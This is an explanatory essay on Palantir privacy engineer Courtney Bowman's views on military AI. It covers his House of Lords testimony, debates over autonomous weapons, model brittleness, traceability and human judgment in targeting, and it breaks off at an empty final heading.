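# Courtney Bowman on responsible military AI and ethics in defense technology

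## Bowman's role at Palantir and the case for democracies fielding military AI

Courtney Bowman is Global Director of Privacy and Civil Liberties Engineering at Palantir Technologies, an American software company whose customers include the British, American and allied armed forces. Bowman holds that democracies should build and deploy AI for defense, that people should still make the decisions about lethal force, and that ethical commitments matter little until they shape actual systems, training and purchases. Bowman has made parts of this case in person and other parts in signed letters. Palantir has published still more of it under the company's name alone, and those documents represent the company's position, which may differ from Bowman's on some points.

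### Career and public record

Before joining Palantir, Bowman earned degrees in physics and philosophy at Stanford University and worked at Google as a quantitative and economic analyst, according to RegHorizon's biography, *Courtney Bowman*. An older biography from the University of Haifa, also titled *Courtney Bowman*, describes Bowman's work with local government, including police, health and social services, on sharing information between agencies.

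Bowman's privacy and civil liberties engineering team tries to change the product so that users find rules easy to follow and hard to break, for instance by controlling who can open a record or what an analyst sees before acting. Lawyers have the separate job of telling the company what those rules require. The team also talks to privacy advocates and uses their concerns to inform the design. Palantir's *AI ethics and governance* applies the same approach to AI, from the underlying data to the user interface and how people use the system to make decisions.

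A March 2026 letter that Bowman signed moves from privacy to war. It told the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that Palantir treats legal duties as only "the floor" when it assesses risk (Palantir, 2026). Bowman wrote that the company had begun building principles from the law of war into its defense platform several years earlier, although no law or customer required it. The letter does not name any specific feature. It is also Palantir's account of its own conduct, and Palantir sells the platform and employs Bowman's team.

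Palantir's *Submission to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee* (2023) describes the platforms the company supplies to armed forces. These platforms combine data from separate systems and in different formats, much of it highly sensitive. Staff use the data for routine jobs such as maintaining warships and managing personnel, and for intelligence, surveillance and finding targets. All of these uses involve AI features.

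Palantir's Maven Smart System supports targeting for US forces. It analyzes data from satellites, drones, radars, other sensors and intelligence reports to identify potential targets (Hudson, 2026, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*). In a conversation published by the Carnegie Endowment, the journalist Katrina Manson described the original idea as a "Google Earth for war", in which a user could click a white dot on a single digital map, take its coordinate and target it. Google did not renew its part in the Pentagon's Maven project, and the idea's backer called Palantir. A five-year contract then opened Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it long-term status.

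Much of Bowman's public commentary on AI concerns ordinary organizations. In an interview with CTOvision, Bowman advised executives to test their systems, keep humans in the loop and help them understand what the systems mean for civil liberties. On a podcast summarized in OODA Loop's *Courtney Bowman, Privacy and Civil Liberties Engineer, Palantir Technologies*, Bowman discussed protecting privacy while using data in a crisis. Bowman also took part in a Stanford class on military AI with Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Mike Kaul of the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, a Pentagon office. Stanford PACS lists the topics as cooperation between government and technology firms, the geopolitics of AI governance, and the ethics of autonomous weapons. In December 2021 Bowman was the guest on *The Global AI Arms Race and the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an episode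 of the podcast Techtopia hosted by a former Palantir colleague.

The fullest record of Bowman's own words on weapons is the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the transcript of a House of Lords session on 20 April 2023. Three other witnesses also gave evidence: Kenneth Payne, professor of strategy at King's College London; James Black of the research institute RAND Europe; and Keith Dear, a former intelligence officer then at Fujitsu. The committee titled its report *Proceed with Caution*, and the UK Government responded in February 2024 with *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). Bowman and Jagasia's *OSTP National Priorities on AI*, a letter from the two Palantir colleagues to the White House science office, cites the Lords evidence.

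Few of Bowman's statements on military AI from 2024 to 2026 have surfaced. The main text from those years is the letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which mostly defends Palantir's work for US immigration authorities. Bowman's position on weapons is therefore known largely from testimony that predates Maven's new status by almost three years.

### Legal and technical terms

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in war. Two of its rules matter most for targeting, and an attack must satisfy both. Distinction is the duty to attack only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A tank beside a clinic is a military target, so a strike on it can satisfy distinction but still be unlawful because the expected harm to people in the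 clinic is excessive.

Palantir recommended that the Lords start from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition describes what the weapon does rather than how it works, so new techniques will not make it obsolete. It covers defensive systems on ships as well as offensive weapons. Palantir also called it imperfect, because a focus on full autonomy neglects partly autonomous weapons that raise many of the same problems.

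The boundary is hard to police. Payne placed the Harpy, a loitering munition that can wait in the air for a target, in a "grey area" because outsiders struggle to tell how much of a mission it can carry out alone.

A decision-support system gathers or ranks information, or recommends an action, and leaves the decision to a person. Software that marks a possible missile launcher in a satellite image for an officer to assess is decision support, while a drone that finds the launcher and strikes it without a further human decision is an autonomous weapon. "Human in the loop" means that the system cannot complete a consequential action until a person decides. Palantir, whose own products include decision-support systems, warned the Lords against treating such systems as harmless, since automation that shapes what an officer sees can raise the same ethical questions as an autonomous weapon.

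### The argument from democratic competition

The case for fielding these tools appears most fully in Palantir's written submission, and Bowman's testimony fills in parts of it. Reduced to its steps, it runs as follows:

1. Adversaries are probably already in a race to develop and adopt military AI.
2. Democracies' armed forces need effective tools to make informed decisions, to deter opponents of similar strength and to prevail in a war.
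3. Those tools should uphold the traditions that make a society worth defending. They should help forces limit civilian harm and obey IHL, and they should leave life-and-death decisions with people who can answer for them.
4. Democracies should therefore compete, but on their own principled terms and without a "blank check" for technology.

Without the requirement to uphold those traditions, this would be the familiar case for keeping up with a rival. The requirement makes even a powerful tool unfit if no one could use it lawfully. Palantir wrote that IHL is binding "at all times", so on paper the law prevails whenever it conflicts with military advantage.

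The argument optimistically assumes that military effectiveness and lawful conduct rarely conflict, but how often they do is a factual matter. Palantir holds that good AI shortens the whole decision process while giving people more time for the parts that need judgment. Bowman told the Lords much the same, describing software that picks out potential targets in satellite images so that people can decide quickly and still reach decisions that are "defensible". In the March 2026 letter, he recalled that Palantir's founders rejected the idea that security must come at the expense of privacy. The military argument follows the same reasoning, with lawful conduct in place of privacy. This is plausible for sorting images, but much less so when a commander has ninety seconds and a proper check for civilians takes five minutes. If the commander skips the check to act in time, the argument's own condition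 of lawful conduct is not met.

The premises support competing in military capability, but they also leave open which tools to build, because a democracy does not necessarily need a weapon that a rival has. Black told the Lords that if Britain found drone swarms ethically unacceptable, for example, it could invest in ways to defeat them. Palantir's position allows for that choice, since the company doubted that any general-purpose autonomous weapon would meet legal and ethical standards. It thought a narrow one might, such as a weapon built to attack tanks in certain weather and terrain, but that even this might prove unfit to field after years of development.

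The argument also assumes that respect for law separates democracies from their adversaries, which Palantir states as part of "who we are". But this is a claim about how governments behave, and that can change. Bowman's letter addresses this indirectly by promising lasting support for the institutions behind "imperfect but still functioning democracies", whatever their political orientation. That promise is a reason not to drop a customer after an election, but it gives little guidance on what to do when a democratic customer stops keeping to the terms.

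### An arms race and a race to be trusted

Near the end of the Lords session, Lord Hamilton asked how far other countries' programs were pushing Britain to develop autonomous weapons. Bowman saw some use in the pressure if it moved the Ministry of Defence to make progress. Bowman added that there is "also a race towards ethical, responsible and trustworthy deployment", and thought Britain could help lead it.

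Bowman had already suggested why a country might want to win such a race. A country behind the United States and China could move quickly while borrowing some principles from "slow AI", an approach that earlier witnesses had urged on the committee. It could then build systems that keep working, which might give it an advantage over a longer period. His argument is convincing where ethics and reliability coincide. A model that misreads unfamiliar terrain endangers civilians and also fails the army that bought it, so the army has a selfish reason to demand better. The argument is less convincing where restraint means giving up a military advantage, because a rival that doesn't show the same restraint would gain that advantage.

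Payne's evidence bears on that kind of restraint. Payne expected the public to hold machines to a higher standard than soldiers in sparing civilians, but suspected that a security dilemma would leave military AI with less exacting standards than driverless cars or medicine. In a security dilemma, one state arms to protect itself, others see a threat and arm in response, and none ends up safer. Dear also pointed out that financial regulators can force every trader to accept a delay that guards against machine error, but nobody can impose such a delay on both sides of a war.

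A race to be trustworthy also requires a way to tell who is ahead. Black observed that outsiders can hardly know what rules a deployed system follows, and that its owner can change them instantly. A state that holds back may get no credit for it, and it cannot be sure that its rival is doing the same.

Payne readily called the competition an arms race, but warned against a one-sided picture of it. Western countries "project our fears on to China", Payne said, while China sees itself as behind the West in AI and in science generally. Russia's performance in Ukraine had likewise shown its army to be weaker than many had feared. If planners in Beijing reason from the same first premise as Palantir, each side will take the other's preparations as evidence of a race, and the race will become real partly because of that shared belief.

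Fielding military AI can also undercut the deterrence it is supposed to provide. Payne described a RAND war game with teams of humans and machines on both sides. Neither side knew how much of its decision-making the other had automated, so each had reason to strike early, and the conflict escalated fast. A single tabletop exercise is weak evidence of how likely such an outcome is in a real crisis. Still, in its submission, Palantir acknowledges the danger of "unintended spirals" and asks for a particularly high bar when AI feeds into decisions about going to war.

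Payne still did not recommend abstaining. Payne thought the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development was "wholly unrealistic", again because of the security dilemma, and doubted that arms control would work for a technology so hard to define and monitor. Bowman's first premise therefore stands, but Payne's evidence weakens the hope that competition will raise standards by itself. States that want high standards will have to accept some disadvantage to keep them, which is close to Black's advice that Britain should stay out of a "race to the bottom".

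### Karp's duty to the nation

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, defends military AI on different grounds. In April 2026 the company posted on X a 22-point summary of *The Technological Republic*, the book Karp wrote with Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs. DW thought the summary read like a political manifesto. According to the summary, Silicon Valley owes a "moral debt" to the country that made its rise possible, and its engineers should help defend that country, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'*. Palantir also argues that the atomic age is ending and that deterrence will come to depend on AI. In its view, American companies should therefore build AI weapons and not give in to protesters, since adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates".

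Karp and Bowman both start from a rival who is arming. Karp places a duty on engineers because public money and partnership with government built their industry, and that duty holds whether or not a given product is any good. The argument in the 2023 submission is about tools, and it doesn't support a tool that nobody can use lawfully. The two positions are compatible up to a point, since an engineer could accept Karp's duty and fulfill it by refusing to release a bad targeting model.

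Bowman and Karp differ more sharply over debate. Bowman told the Lords that working out the norms of future warfare is a "collective societal enterprise" and that society should not outsource its morality to companies. That view is hard to reconcile with Karp's dismissal of debate as theater, even though Karp was discussing whether to build AI weapons and Bowman was discussing the rules for using them.

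In a statement to a Senate forum on AI and defense, Karp warned that AI's dangers could outweigh its benefits without proper legislative, ethical and regulatory standards. Karp also wrote in July 2023 that hesitation over military AI "will be punished", as Fortune (2023) reported. Bowman shares some of Karp's dislike of standing aside, and wrote in the March 2026 letter that the answer is not "to flee from complex problems".

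Bowman's version differs in that it can, in principle, end in a refusal. According to the same letter, Palantir regularly turns down work that does not fit its values. The letter contains no examples, so an outsider cannot tell whether the company has ever turned down a military project on these grounds.

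## Why Bowman finds abstract AI ethics inadequate, and what should replace it

A company needs a way to judge a military system before it can refuse to build it on ethical grounds. Bowman thinks general principles and thought experiments are a poor basis for that judgment because they leave out the design choices that determine how a system behaves once soldiers use it.

### The complaint against abstraction

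Bowman criticized abstract AI ethics at several points during the session of the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee. Asked about safeguards, Bowman warned that debating at an "ethereal level" would lose sight of matters that technologists know how to address, such as when a person should step into a chain of automated actions. An engineer has to decide where that step goes, even if a committee has agreed only that people must stay in control.

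Bowman also complained about "trolleyology", a word that comes from a philosophers' puzzle in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it toward one. In the driverless-car version, the car must hit somebody, and the puzzle is to decide whom. Everyone in these puzzles knows the facts, but an officer looking at a possible missile launcher on a screen may not know whether it is a launcher, how old the image is, or how often the software gets such images wrong. Bowman held that the real ethical problems appear in situations like this, where technologists can see what soldiers face.

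Bowman also used fairness as an example. He told the committee that no data is free of bias, since every sensor records only part of the world. Engineers turn fairness into numerical measures, but they cannot maximize all of them at once, so someone has to choose which to favor. Bowman and Jagasia made the same point in Palantir's *Response to the Office of Science and Technology Policy*, their 2023 letter to the White House, where they called maximizing every measure together a mathematical impossibility.

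Suppose, for example, that a model classifies 1,000 vehicles in each of two districts, and that 500 are military in the first but only 100 in the second. In both districts, the model catches 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 10% of the civilian ones, so civilian drivers face the same risk of being wrongly flagged. In the first district it flags 450 military vehicles and 50 civilian ones, so 90% of its flags are right. In the second it flags 90 of each, so an officer who trusts a flag will be wrong half the time. To make flags in the second district equally trustworthy while still catching 90% of military vehicles, engineers would have to cut the false-flag rate there to about 1%, which would leave civilians in the first district at higher risk than those in the second.

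Neither an instruction to "be fair" nor the arithmetic settles which measure should take priority, so general moral argument is still needed. Bowman accepted this by saying that such choices belong in public debate.

### From the laboratory to the field

Finally, Bowman criticized programs that spend their time "admiring the problem". Bowman said these programs build interesting tools in laboratories, but the tools then fall short in use. The alternative is a way of working that begins with deciding what to test.

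In its submission to the Lords, Palantir argued that nobody can judge an AI model in isolation. It described a targeting process in which a vision model finds a possible target in satellite data, a user tasks another sensor to collect more data automatically, and the software presents everything to a person, who decides. Testing the vision model alone would measure its error rate on images, but not whether the combined display hides the model's uncertainty or whether analysts use the second sensor only to confirm what they already believe.

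Bowman then wants the whole system put into realistic use early, an approach Bowman calls "field to learn". Bowman gave this answer when Lord Fairfax asked each witness for a single recommendation. In the letter to the White House office, Bowman and Jagasia proposed it as a remedy for AI that reaches users without proper testing or training. They also wanted ethicists and policymakers to see the trials. Their model was the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, the Pentagon group that ran Project Maven, which they called perhaps the government's most successful AI project. Palantir supplies software for Maven, so Bowman and Jagasia had an interest in praising it.

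Data needs checking when people collect it and again when they test the model. Bowman told CTOvision that examining data for bias can reveal older bias in an organization's own practices. In the same interview, his Palantir colleague Anthony Bak said his first advice to executives was not to do AI at all, and to put their data in order before spending money on AI.

A model needs maintenance after delivery. Bowman and Jagasia recommended contracts that require updates over time instead of a fixed capability. Bowman also urged the Lords to make lasting performance a "hard requirement" for developers, partly to protect against hype. Payment on delivery rewards a good demonstration, but a contract that also sets a minimum accuracy on unfamiliar terrain two years later gives the supplier a reason to keep the model working.

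### Traceability as a set of tasks

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020: its systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Traceable means roughly that the relevant staff can understand how a system was developed and inspect its methods and data. Palantir (2023) made this principle more specific in a response to Tradewind, a Pentagon program for buying AI.

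Suppose that a model for finding tanks in satellite images starts to mark tractors as tanks. Under the practices in the Tradewind response, the work would go like this:

1. An analyst flags the mistake, and engineers run the same image through earlier versions of the model. If the error first appears in version six, they compare it with version five.
2. They can make that comparison because the team has kept the code, training settings and release notes for every version.
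3. If the code did not change, they follow the training images back to their sources and check each processing step and label. They might find a new batch of images in which someone had labeled tractors as armor.
4. They correct the labels, retrain the model and test it separately on different kinds of scene, since a good average can conceal a bad result in one of them.
5. A "black team" corrupts the data or simulates an attack to find out what makes the model fail.
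6. Once the model is in use, an alert tells the team when incoming images differ markedly from the training data.

An inspector could check whether a supplier does each of these things, but would find it much harder to check a system against the word "traceable" alone, so the example supports Bowman's case for detail. Traceability helps engineers find the cause of an error, but it leaves open how many errors are acceptable and whether the military should build the system at all.

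Palantir's response deals with that last question separately, under the heading "Don't solve problems that shouldn't be solved". Its example is software that tries to predict people's sexual orientation from their faces. A team can reject such a project before writing any code, but only by applying a general moral principle. Bowman's method therefore works best as an addition to principles rather than a complete replacement for them.

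### The proposal to regulate brittleness

Brittleness is the tendency of a trained model to fail when its data, surroundings or use differ from what its builders planned for. Palantir told the Lords that suppliers and buyers often ignore or misunderstand it, and that some deliberately misrepresent it to win business. The company attributed part of the confusion to the term "machine learning", which suggests that a system keeps learning as it works. Engineers normally fix a model's parameters at the end of training and change them only when they issue a new version. This makes the model predictable enough to test, but it does not adapt when the enemy changes tactics.

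Palantir proposed formal regulation that would require developers to state a system's limits and the conditions in which it works. Developers would remain responsible for the system's performance after delivery, through maintenance commitments and product liability. They would also have to give up hype, including language that makes software sound human, and make only claims that others can verify.

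The company suggested, as one option, using Article 36 reviews, the checks on new weapons that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires. Reviewers already ask whether international law would prohibit a weapon in some or all circumstances, and they would also ask where its model can be relied on. A munition that reliably found tanks in desert trials might pass for desert use but need more evidence before use over snow.

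Relying on Article 36 could leave out much of what Palantir sells. It applies to a new weapon, means or method of warfare, and a government might conclude that software that only recommends targets is none of these. The rule would then cover an autonomous drone but not the decision-support system that helped an officer decide where to send it.

In person, Bowman sounded less keen on regulation than Palantir's written submission. Lord Lisvane, who chaired the committee, asked whether longer-lasting systems would come about by themselves or would need regulation and international agreement. "I do not know that regulation is necessary," Bowman replied, adding that it might be useful but that direct guidance and firmer demands on suppliers were one way to get results. The difference may be between Bowman and the company, or only one of emphasis. Earlier in the session Bowman had said that brittleness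 got too little attention in thinking about regulation, and the letter to the White House office, which Bowman signed, supports rules made industry by industry. The choice matters in practice because a regulation would bind all suppliers, not just those who sign a particular contract.

### Munn's objection: who enforces any of this?

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, shares Bowman's impatience with principles but judges them more harshly. Munn considers them contested, because a company can define "fairness" to suit a product it has already planned; isolated, because the industry and the degrees that lead into it largely ignore ethics; and toothless, because nothing happens to a company that breaks them.

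Munn cites an experiment in which researchers told software developers and students to consider a professional code of ethics. Their decisions did not differ noticeably from those of a control group. In interviews at five companies working on AI, every participant agreed that ethics was important but said their development work took no account of it. Five companies is a small sample, and the evidence concerns software developers rather than soldiers, who already work under binding law and military discipline. It is still relevant to Palantir, whose employees are mostly software developers.

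Munn and Bowman agree on much of the remedy. Munn recommends audits during development and "model cards", short documents that report how a model performs in different conditions. Bowman and Jagasia cite the same papers as Munn on both. But Munn also wants bad audits to lead to "lawsuits, fines, or banning from a particular jurisdiction".

By that standard, most of Bowman's remedy is engineering. Version control and better tests make faults easier to find, but they do not oblige anyone to stop using a faulty system. Procurement terms come closer to doing that, since a defense ministry can withhold payment or cancel the contract. That threat is only credible if the ministry could manage without the supplier. Bowman recognized the danger of lock-in and recommended open interfaces and common data standards so that customers could switch suppliers. In Civil Service World's *The government's overreliance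 on firms like Palantir is undermining its vision*, an MP argues that Britain already depends too much on companies like Palantir. Palantir has a £240 million agreement with the Ministry of Defence.

A contract also protects only the parties to it. A ministry that cares more about speed than accuracy may excuse a supplier's errors, and a family living beside a wrongly chosen target has no say. Product liability, which Palantir's submission mentions, could give outsiders a remedy, but the company did not specify who could sue. Its Tradewind response carries a notice that the document creates no warranty. Such notices are routine, but this one means that a customer would have to write the recommended practices into a contract to make them binding.

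### Who pays for the lessons

When an organization fields a system to learn from it, somebody suffers the consequences of its mistakes. An error in a model that forecasts supplies leaves a unit short of spare parts, but an error in a model that nominates targets may kill people who never agreed to take part in a trial.

Bowman's wording partly addresses this worry. In the committee's transcript, Bowman recommends tests in "near-live situations" and work with Ministry of Defence partners in "near real-life settings", which sounds more like exercises than combat. The British army ran a trial of this kind in 2021 during Exercise Spring Storm in Estonia, where soldiers used a new machine-learning tool to process complex data and speed up planning, according to the UK Government. A mistake in such an exercise wastes time but is unlikely to kill anyone.

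However, Bowman's closing recommendation was to move quickly to "real-world operational deployment", which could include combat. Bowman did not say what standard a system should have to meet first. Keith Dear, the former intelligence officer on the panel, suggested measuring how often people make mistakes in a simulator, then putting the machine through the same scenarios. Kenneth Payne's evidence suggests that even this test would miss some failures. War is often a search for surprise, Payne said, so nobody can know in advance what data a system will need.

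Some faults will therefore appear only in a real war. The military could still limit the harm by first running a new targeting model alongside human analysts, with nobody acting on its output. The field-to-learn approach is much easier to defend if it includes this stage.

### *Proceed with Caution* and the government's reply

The Lords committee published its report in December 2023 after hearing 35 witnesses and receiving nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). The government had promised to be "ambitious, safe and responsible" with military AI, and the committee said this "must be translated into practical implementation", as quoted in UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*. Bowman had asked for much the same, but the committee heard from so many witnesses that the similarity does not show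 Bowman persuaded anyone.

On the points closest to Bowman's evidence and Palantir's submission, the UK Government answered as follows:

| Subject | What the Lords recommended | What the government answered |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Define fully and partially autonomous weapons | Refused, because others might use a definition to argue for a ban |
| Principles | Explain how the ministry will apply its five ethical principles | Agreed, and promised a policy document on "dependable AI" |
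| Data | Audit datasets and have them independently certified where appropriate | Called data essential and said that contracts should confirm the ministry's ownership of it |
| Article 36 reviews | Show Parliament that they work for AI, and set thresholds for a new review | Said that an update which materially changed a weapon would justify a new review, but gave no threshold |

The answer on Article 36 largely fails to address Palantir's concern about brittleness. A brittle model can fail without any update, for instance when the season changes or the enemy repaints its vehicles. A government that repeats its review only when the weapon changes will miss those failures.

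Members of the Lords debated the reply on 19 April 2024 (Hansard, 2024). Lord Mitchell called it "tepid and, on occasion, wrong". Lord Houghton, a former head of the armed forces who advises three companies with an interest in military AI, objected instead that some witnesses had turned the practical problem of managing a battlefield into an enormously complex ethical puzzle. His objection is close to Bowman's complaint about trolleyology. Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) criticised the committee from the other side, describing its conclusions as "hardly radical" and its members as drawn from the security establishment.

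Lisvane gave the government "two cheers", saying it had agreed to examine suppliers' offers more effectively but had not explained how it would set standards for data quality, the way people and machines work together, or the transparency and resilience of weapons. Bowman's remedy depends heavily on procurement, and a ministry needs these standards before it can write them into a contract.

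## How human judgment, audit and law are meant to constrain targeting software

Standards for how people and machines work together need to apply at the points where a person can still change the outcome. Palantir's 2023 submission to the House of Lords traces a target from a satellite image to the decision to strike, which shows where the company expects those points to be.

### From a satellite image to a strike

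A vision model scanning satellite images might mark a truck parked beside a row of houses as a possible missile launcher and rank it for an analyst to review. The model could also miss a real launcher or mistake a farmer's flatbed for one. In a major war, Palantir expects armed forces to tune such models to favor false alarms over misses, because missing something like a nuclear first strike would be disastrous. The company relies on a human in the loop to weed out the false alarms. It also relies on testing, since a brittle model may perform badly on new terrain. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, an April 2025 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of a model trained to find flooded buildings in Houston, which might not work in Russia or Germany.

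A decoy that fools a satellite may also fool the drone or other sensor that a user sends to collect more data automatically. In *Inside the messy ethics of making war with machines*, an article for MIT Technology Review, the journalist Arthur Holland Michel (2023) quotes Bowman on one safeguard, "engineered inefficiencies", which are places where designers deliberately slow the user down. For instance, software that reports an enemy movement might require a second source of intelligence before the user can act on the report. But Holland Michel adds that Palantir's demonstration video of its Artificial Intelligence Platform did not appear to include this step. A demonstration is a sales tool and may leave out both features and failures of the product. *Military demonstrations as digital spectacles*, a study of such promotional material, argues that it obscures malfunctions, mistaken decisions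 and civilian deaths.

The software next combines the images with other intelligence, almost instantly producing an overall picture that might take an analyst hours to assemble. It could wrongly link last week's report to a truck seen this week, or display a doubtful match the same way as a certain one. Palantir's remedy is an interface that shows confidence measures and lets users examine the underlying data and logic, or even requires them to before they continue. This works only if the confidence measures are accurate in current conditions and the software's explanation of its logic is true. CSET warns that large language models can generate false justifications for their recommendations, which can make people more likely to accept a wrong one.

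The system also has data on nearby units' weapons, and suggests one to use against the truck. If it ranks them by speed alone, it could put a large bomb above a slower, smaller weapon that would spare the houses. Palantir therefore wants the officer to see each option's availability, effectiveness and possible collateral effects.

Finally, an officer decides whether the truck is a legitimate target, whether destroying it is a military priority, and whether the expected harm to the people in the houses would be excessive. The officer has an estimate of collateral damage and a no-strike list of places that forces must not attack. The list may be out of date, and the estimate may assume that the families have left. Palantir holds that people should keep making these decisions. Its submission also allows for a person to override an autonomous system after activation, for instance when new information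 shows civilians inside a building.

### Fallbacks, training and records

Palantir wants these systems to fail safe, meaning that designers expect failures and limit the resulting harm. The company proposes a manual override and a mode that turns the AI off if an enemy tampers with it or adapts to it, or if staff find a fault. The unit then needs enough people to do the work by hand. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven in 2022 to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Twenty people could not keep up that pace without the software, so turning it off would mean far fewer strikes. A commander under attack would therefore have a strong reason to keep using a model that had started to look unreliable.

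Training is the company's other main safeguard. Operators should know something about the data behind a model and where the model is less accurate, and practice with it in varied exercises. In the House of Lords transcript *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023), Bowman warned that operators who do not understand a system's limits or its confidence scores will struggle to make sound decisions. CSET would require examinations for operators involved in lethal operations and regular certification for their units.

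Audit gets less attention. Palantir does not ask for audit logs by name in its submission, although it says that a commander or oversight body could question the decision-maker afterward. To question an officer properly about the truck, they would need the images, the model version, the confidence figure on the screen, and a record of which data the officer opened and for how long. Without these, they would depend on the memory of an officer who has a reason to defend the strike. CSET recommends giving each unit an officer who documents both system flaws and user mistakes, as the armed services already do for accidents.

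By 2026 Palantir had automated more of the steps around the human decision. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports for the defense publisher Janes that parts of the platform can be automated so that an operator only approves a target and the system connects sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targets through a phone or tablet. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was more cautious with an earlier system for spotting ambushes, which it first imagined as a device that soldiers would wear on the wrist. Its ethics advisers objected, MIT Technology Review reported, and the agency gave the system to a dedicated operator far behind the action, where deliberate delays are more useful than they would be to someone under fire.

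### Judgment as a procedure

Palantir's moral case for having a human make the last decision is based on judgment and accountability, and does not depend on people being more accurate than machines. An officer looking at the truck has to ask whether it is reasonable to believe it carries a launcher, whether the expected harm to the people in the houses is acceptable, and whether the required checks have produced reliable information. A superior can later ask the officer the same questions and hold them accountable for the answers.

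An autonomous weapon would calculate the probability that certain pixels show a launcher, and might apply a programmed limit on civilian harm. If it destroyed a furniture van, investigators might report that the system makes this mistake in 2% of cases. They could trace the technical cause, but they would find nobody who had formed a belief about that van and could be asked to justify it. Palantir accepts that the machine's error rate might be lower than a person's, but still calls the change from human to machine decisions "a complete shift in kind" that would require new forms of oversight.

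Bowman applied the argument more widely in person, telling the House of Lords committee that even "machine-augmented" decisions shift the emphasis from working through distinction and proportionality toward measuring outcomes. The term covers decisions made with decision-support systems like Palantir's. In MIT Technology Review, he described handing part of human judgment to algorithms as "a rupture" and called for a new ethical construct to deal with it.

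Procedure and outcome are not fully separate. Kenneth Payne, the professor of strategy on the Lords panel, pointed out that international humanitarian law already combines two philosophies, one that gives everybody a right to life and one that sometimes weighs numbers of deaths against each other. An officer who judges proportionality therefore has to consider outcomes too. Bowman also considers outcomes elsewhere in the MIT Technology Review article, where he says that war involves some harm that people have to accept and that "the game is risk reduction".

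The argument also depends on somebody asking the questions. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor quoted in the same article, says there is "not a whole lot of responsibility for accidents in war" even today. The article also cites the scholar M.C. Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the person who made the final decision takes the blame and protects everyone further up the chain. Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026), an opinion piece, goes further, arguing that companies and armed forces keep just enough human control to deflect responsibility. Whether or not that is intended, the officer's signature is a poor safeguard if an investigation never reaches the people who chose the model, set its thresholds or decided how many targets one officer should review.

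### Keith Dear's reply

Keith Dear, the former intelligence officer on the panel, drew the opposite conclusion. He told the House of Lords committee that if machines produced fewer false positives and false negatives than people, especially under pressure, "it would be unethical not to delegate authority to those machines". He imagined a grieving parent suing the Ministry of Defence because it had left a decision to a person when a machine was statistically less likely to err.

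Dear also denied that accountability would disappear. When a soldier makes a mistake, the army asks whether it selected and trained the right person. When a machine makes one, the army could ask the commander who released the system whether he had checked its training data and understood its parameters. Palantir similarly accepts in its submission that if an autonomous weapon did meet its standards, commanders would have to answer for everything the weapon did. Dear and Palantir disagree about whether it is enough for a person to justify trusting the system, or whether someone must also justify each strike.

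Dear's test works best where the right answer is known, such as whether an object in a simulation was a tank. There is no known right answer to whether four civilian deaths would be excessive for destroying that tank. Testers could compare the machine's choices with those of experienced commanders, but that would measure only agreement with the commanders, who may be wrong. Dear still thought a machine's ability to meet the test of proportionality could be measured. Bowman held that nobody knows how to program such value judgments, and that they belong to "moral human agents".

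When Lord Clement-Jones asked Bowman whether he had a different appetite for risk with people and with AI, Bowman replied that both still had their place and that new technologies had to prove themselves in the field. Good enough results would meet this practical objection, but not the one about moral agency. Bowman did not say whether the objection about moral agency should still prevail if a machine one day spared more civilians than the officers it replaced.

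### Self-driving cars and narrow weapons

In 2023 Palantir used self-driving cars to explain why it doubted that autonomous weapons would arrive soon. It quoted years of missed predictions by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, and suggested that full self-driving had hit "a plausibility barrier". It argued that even a car that drove flawlessly in most conditions would probably never be good enough if its rare errors could kill. War is more complicated than traffic, so the prospects for autonomous weapons looked worse.

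Newer evidence undercuts the comparison. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The analysis is the company's own, but Waymo gives half a million rides a week, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a barrier. Dear's point is that a machine that still makes mistakes can be much safer than the people it replaces. Unusual conditions can still cause a system with a very good average to fail. According to the same article, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways on November 11, after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

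Waymo's record is less informative about targeting. Other drivers mostly want to avoid a collision, whereas an enemy tries to make the machine fail. Crashes also leave evidence that a company can count and learn from, but after an air strike the attacker may never find out who was in the building. Everyone agrees that an injury crash is bad, so engineers can aim to reduce the number of such crashes, but an attack that kills civilians may be lawful or unlawful depending on what the attacker expected to gain.

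Waymo's success does fit the exception Palantir made for narrow weapons. The company allowed that an autonomous weapon might work within an "operational design domain", a defined set of conditions outside which nobody may use it. Ships already have automatic missile defenses, which operate over open water and have seconds to respond. For an offensive weapon, such as the tank hunter in its submission, Palantir would require conditions with little of the usual confusion of war. Commanders would also have to accept a known rate of potentially lethal error, show that military necessity justified it, and still meet their duties of distinction and proportionality. Driverless taxis make it more plausible that engineers could build such a weapon. The freeway ban shows that someone must also notice when conditions have moved outside the domain.

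### What counts as control

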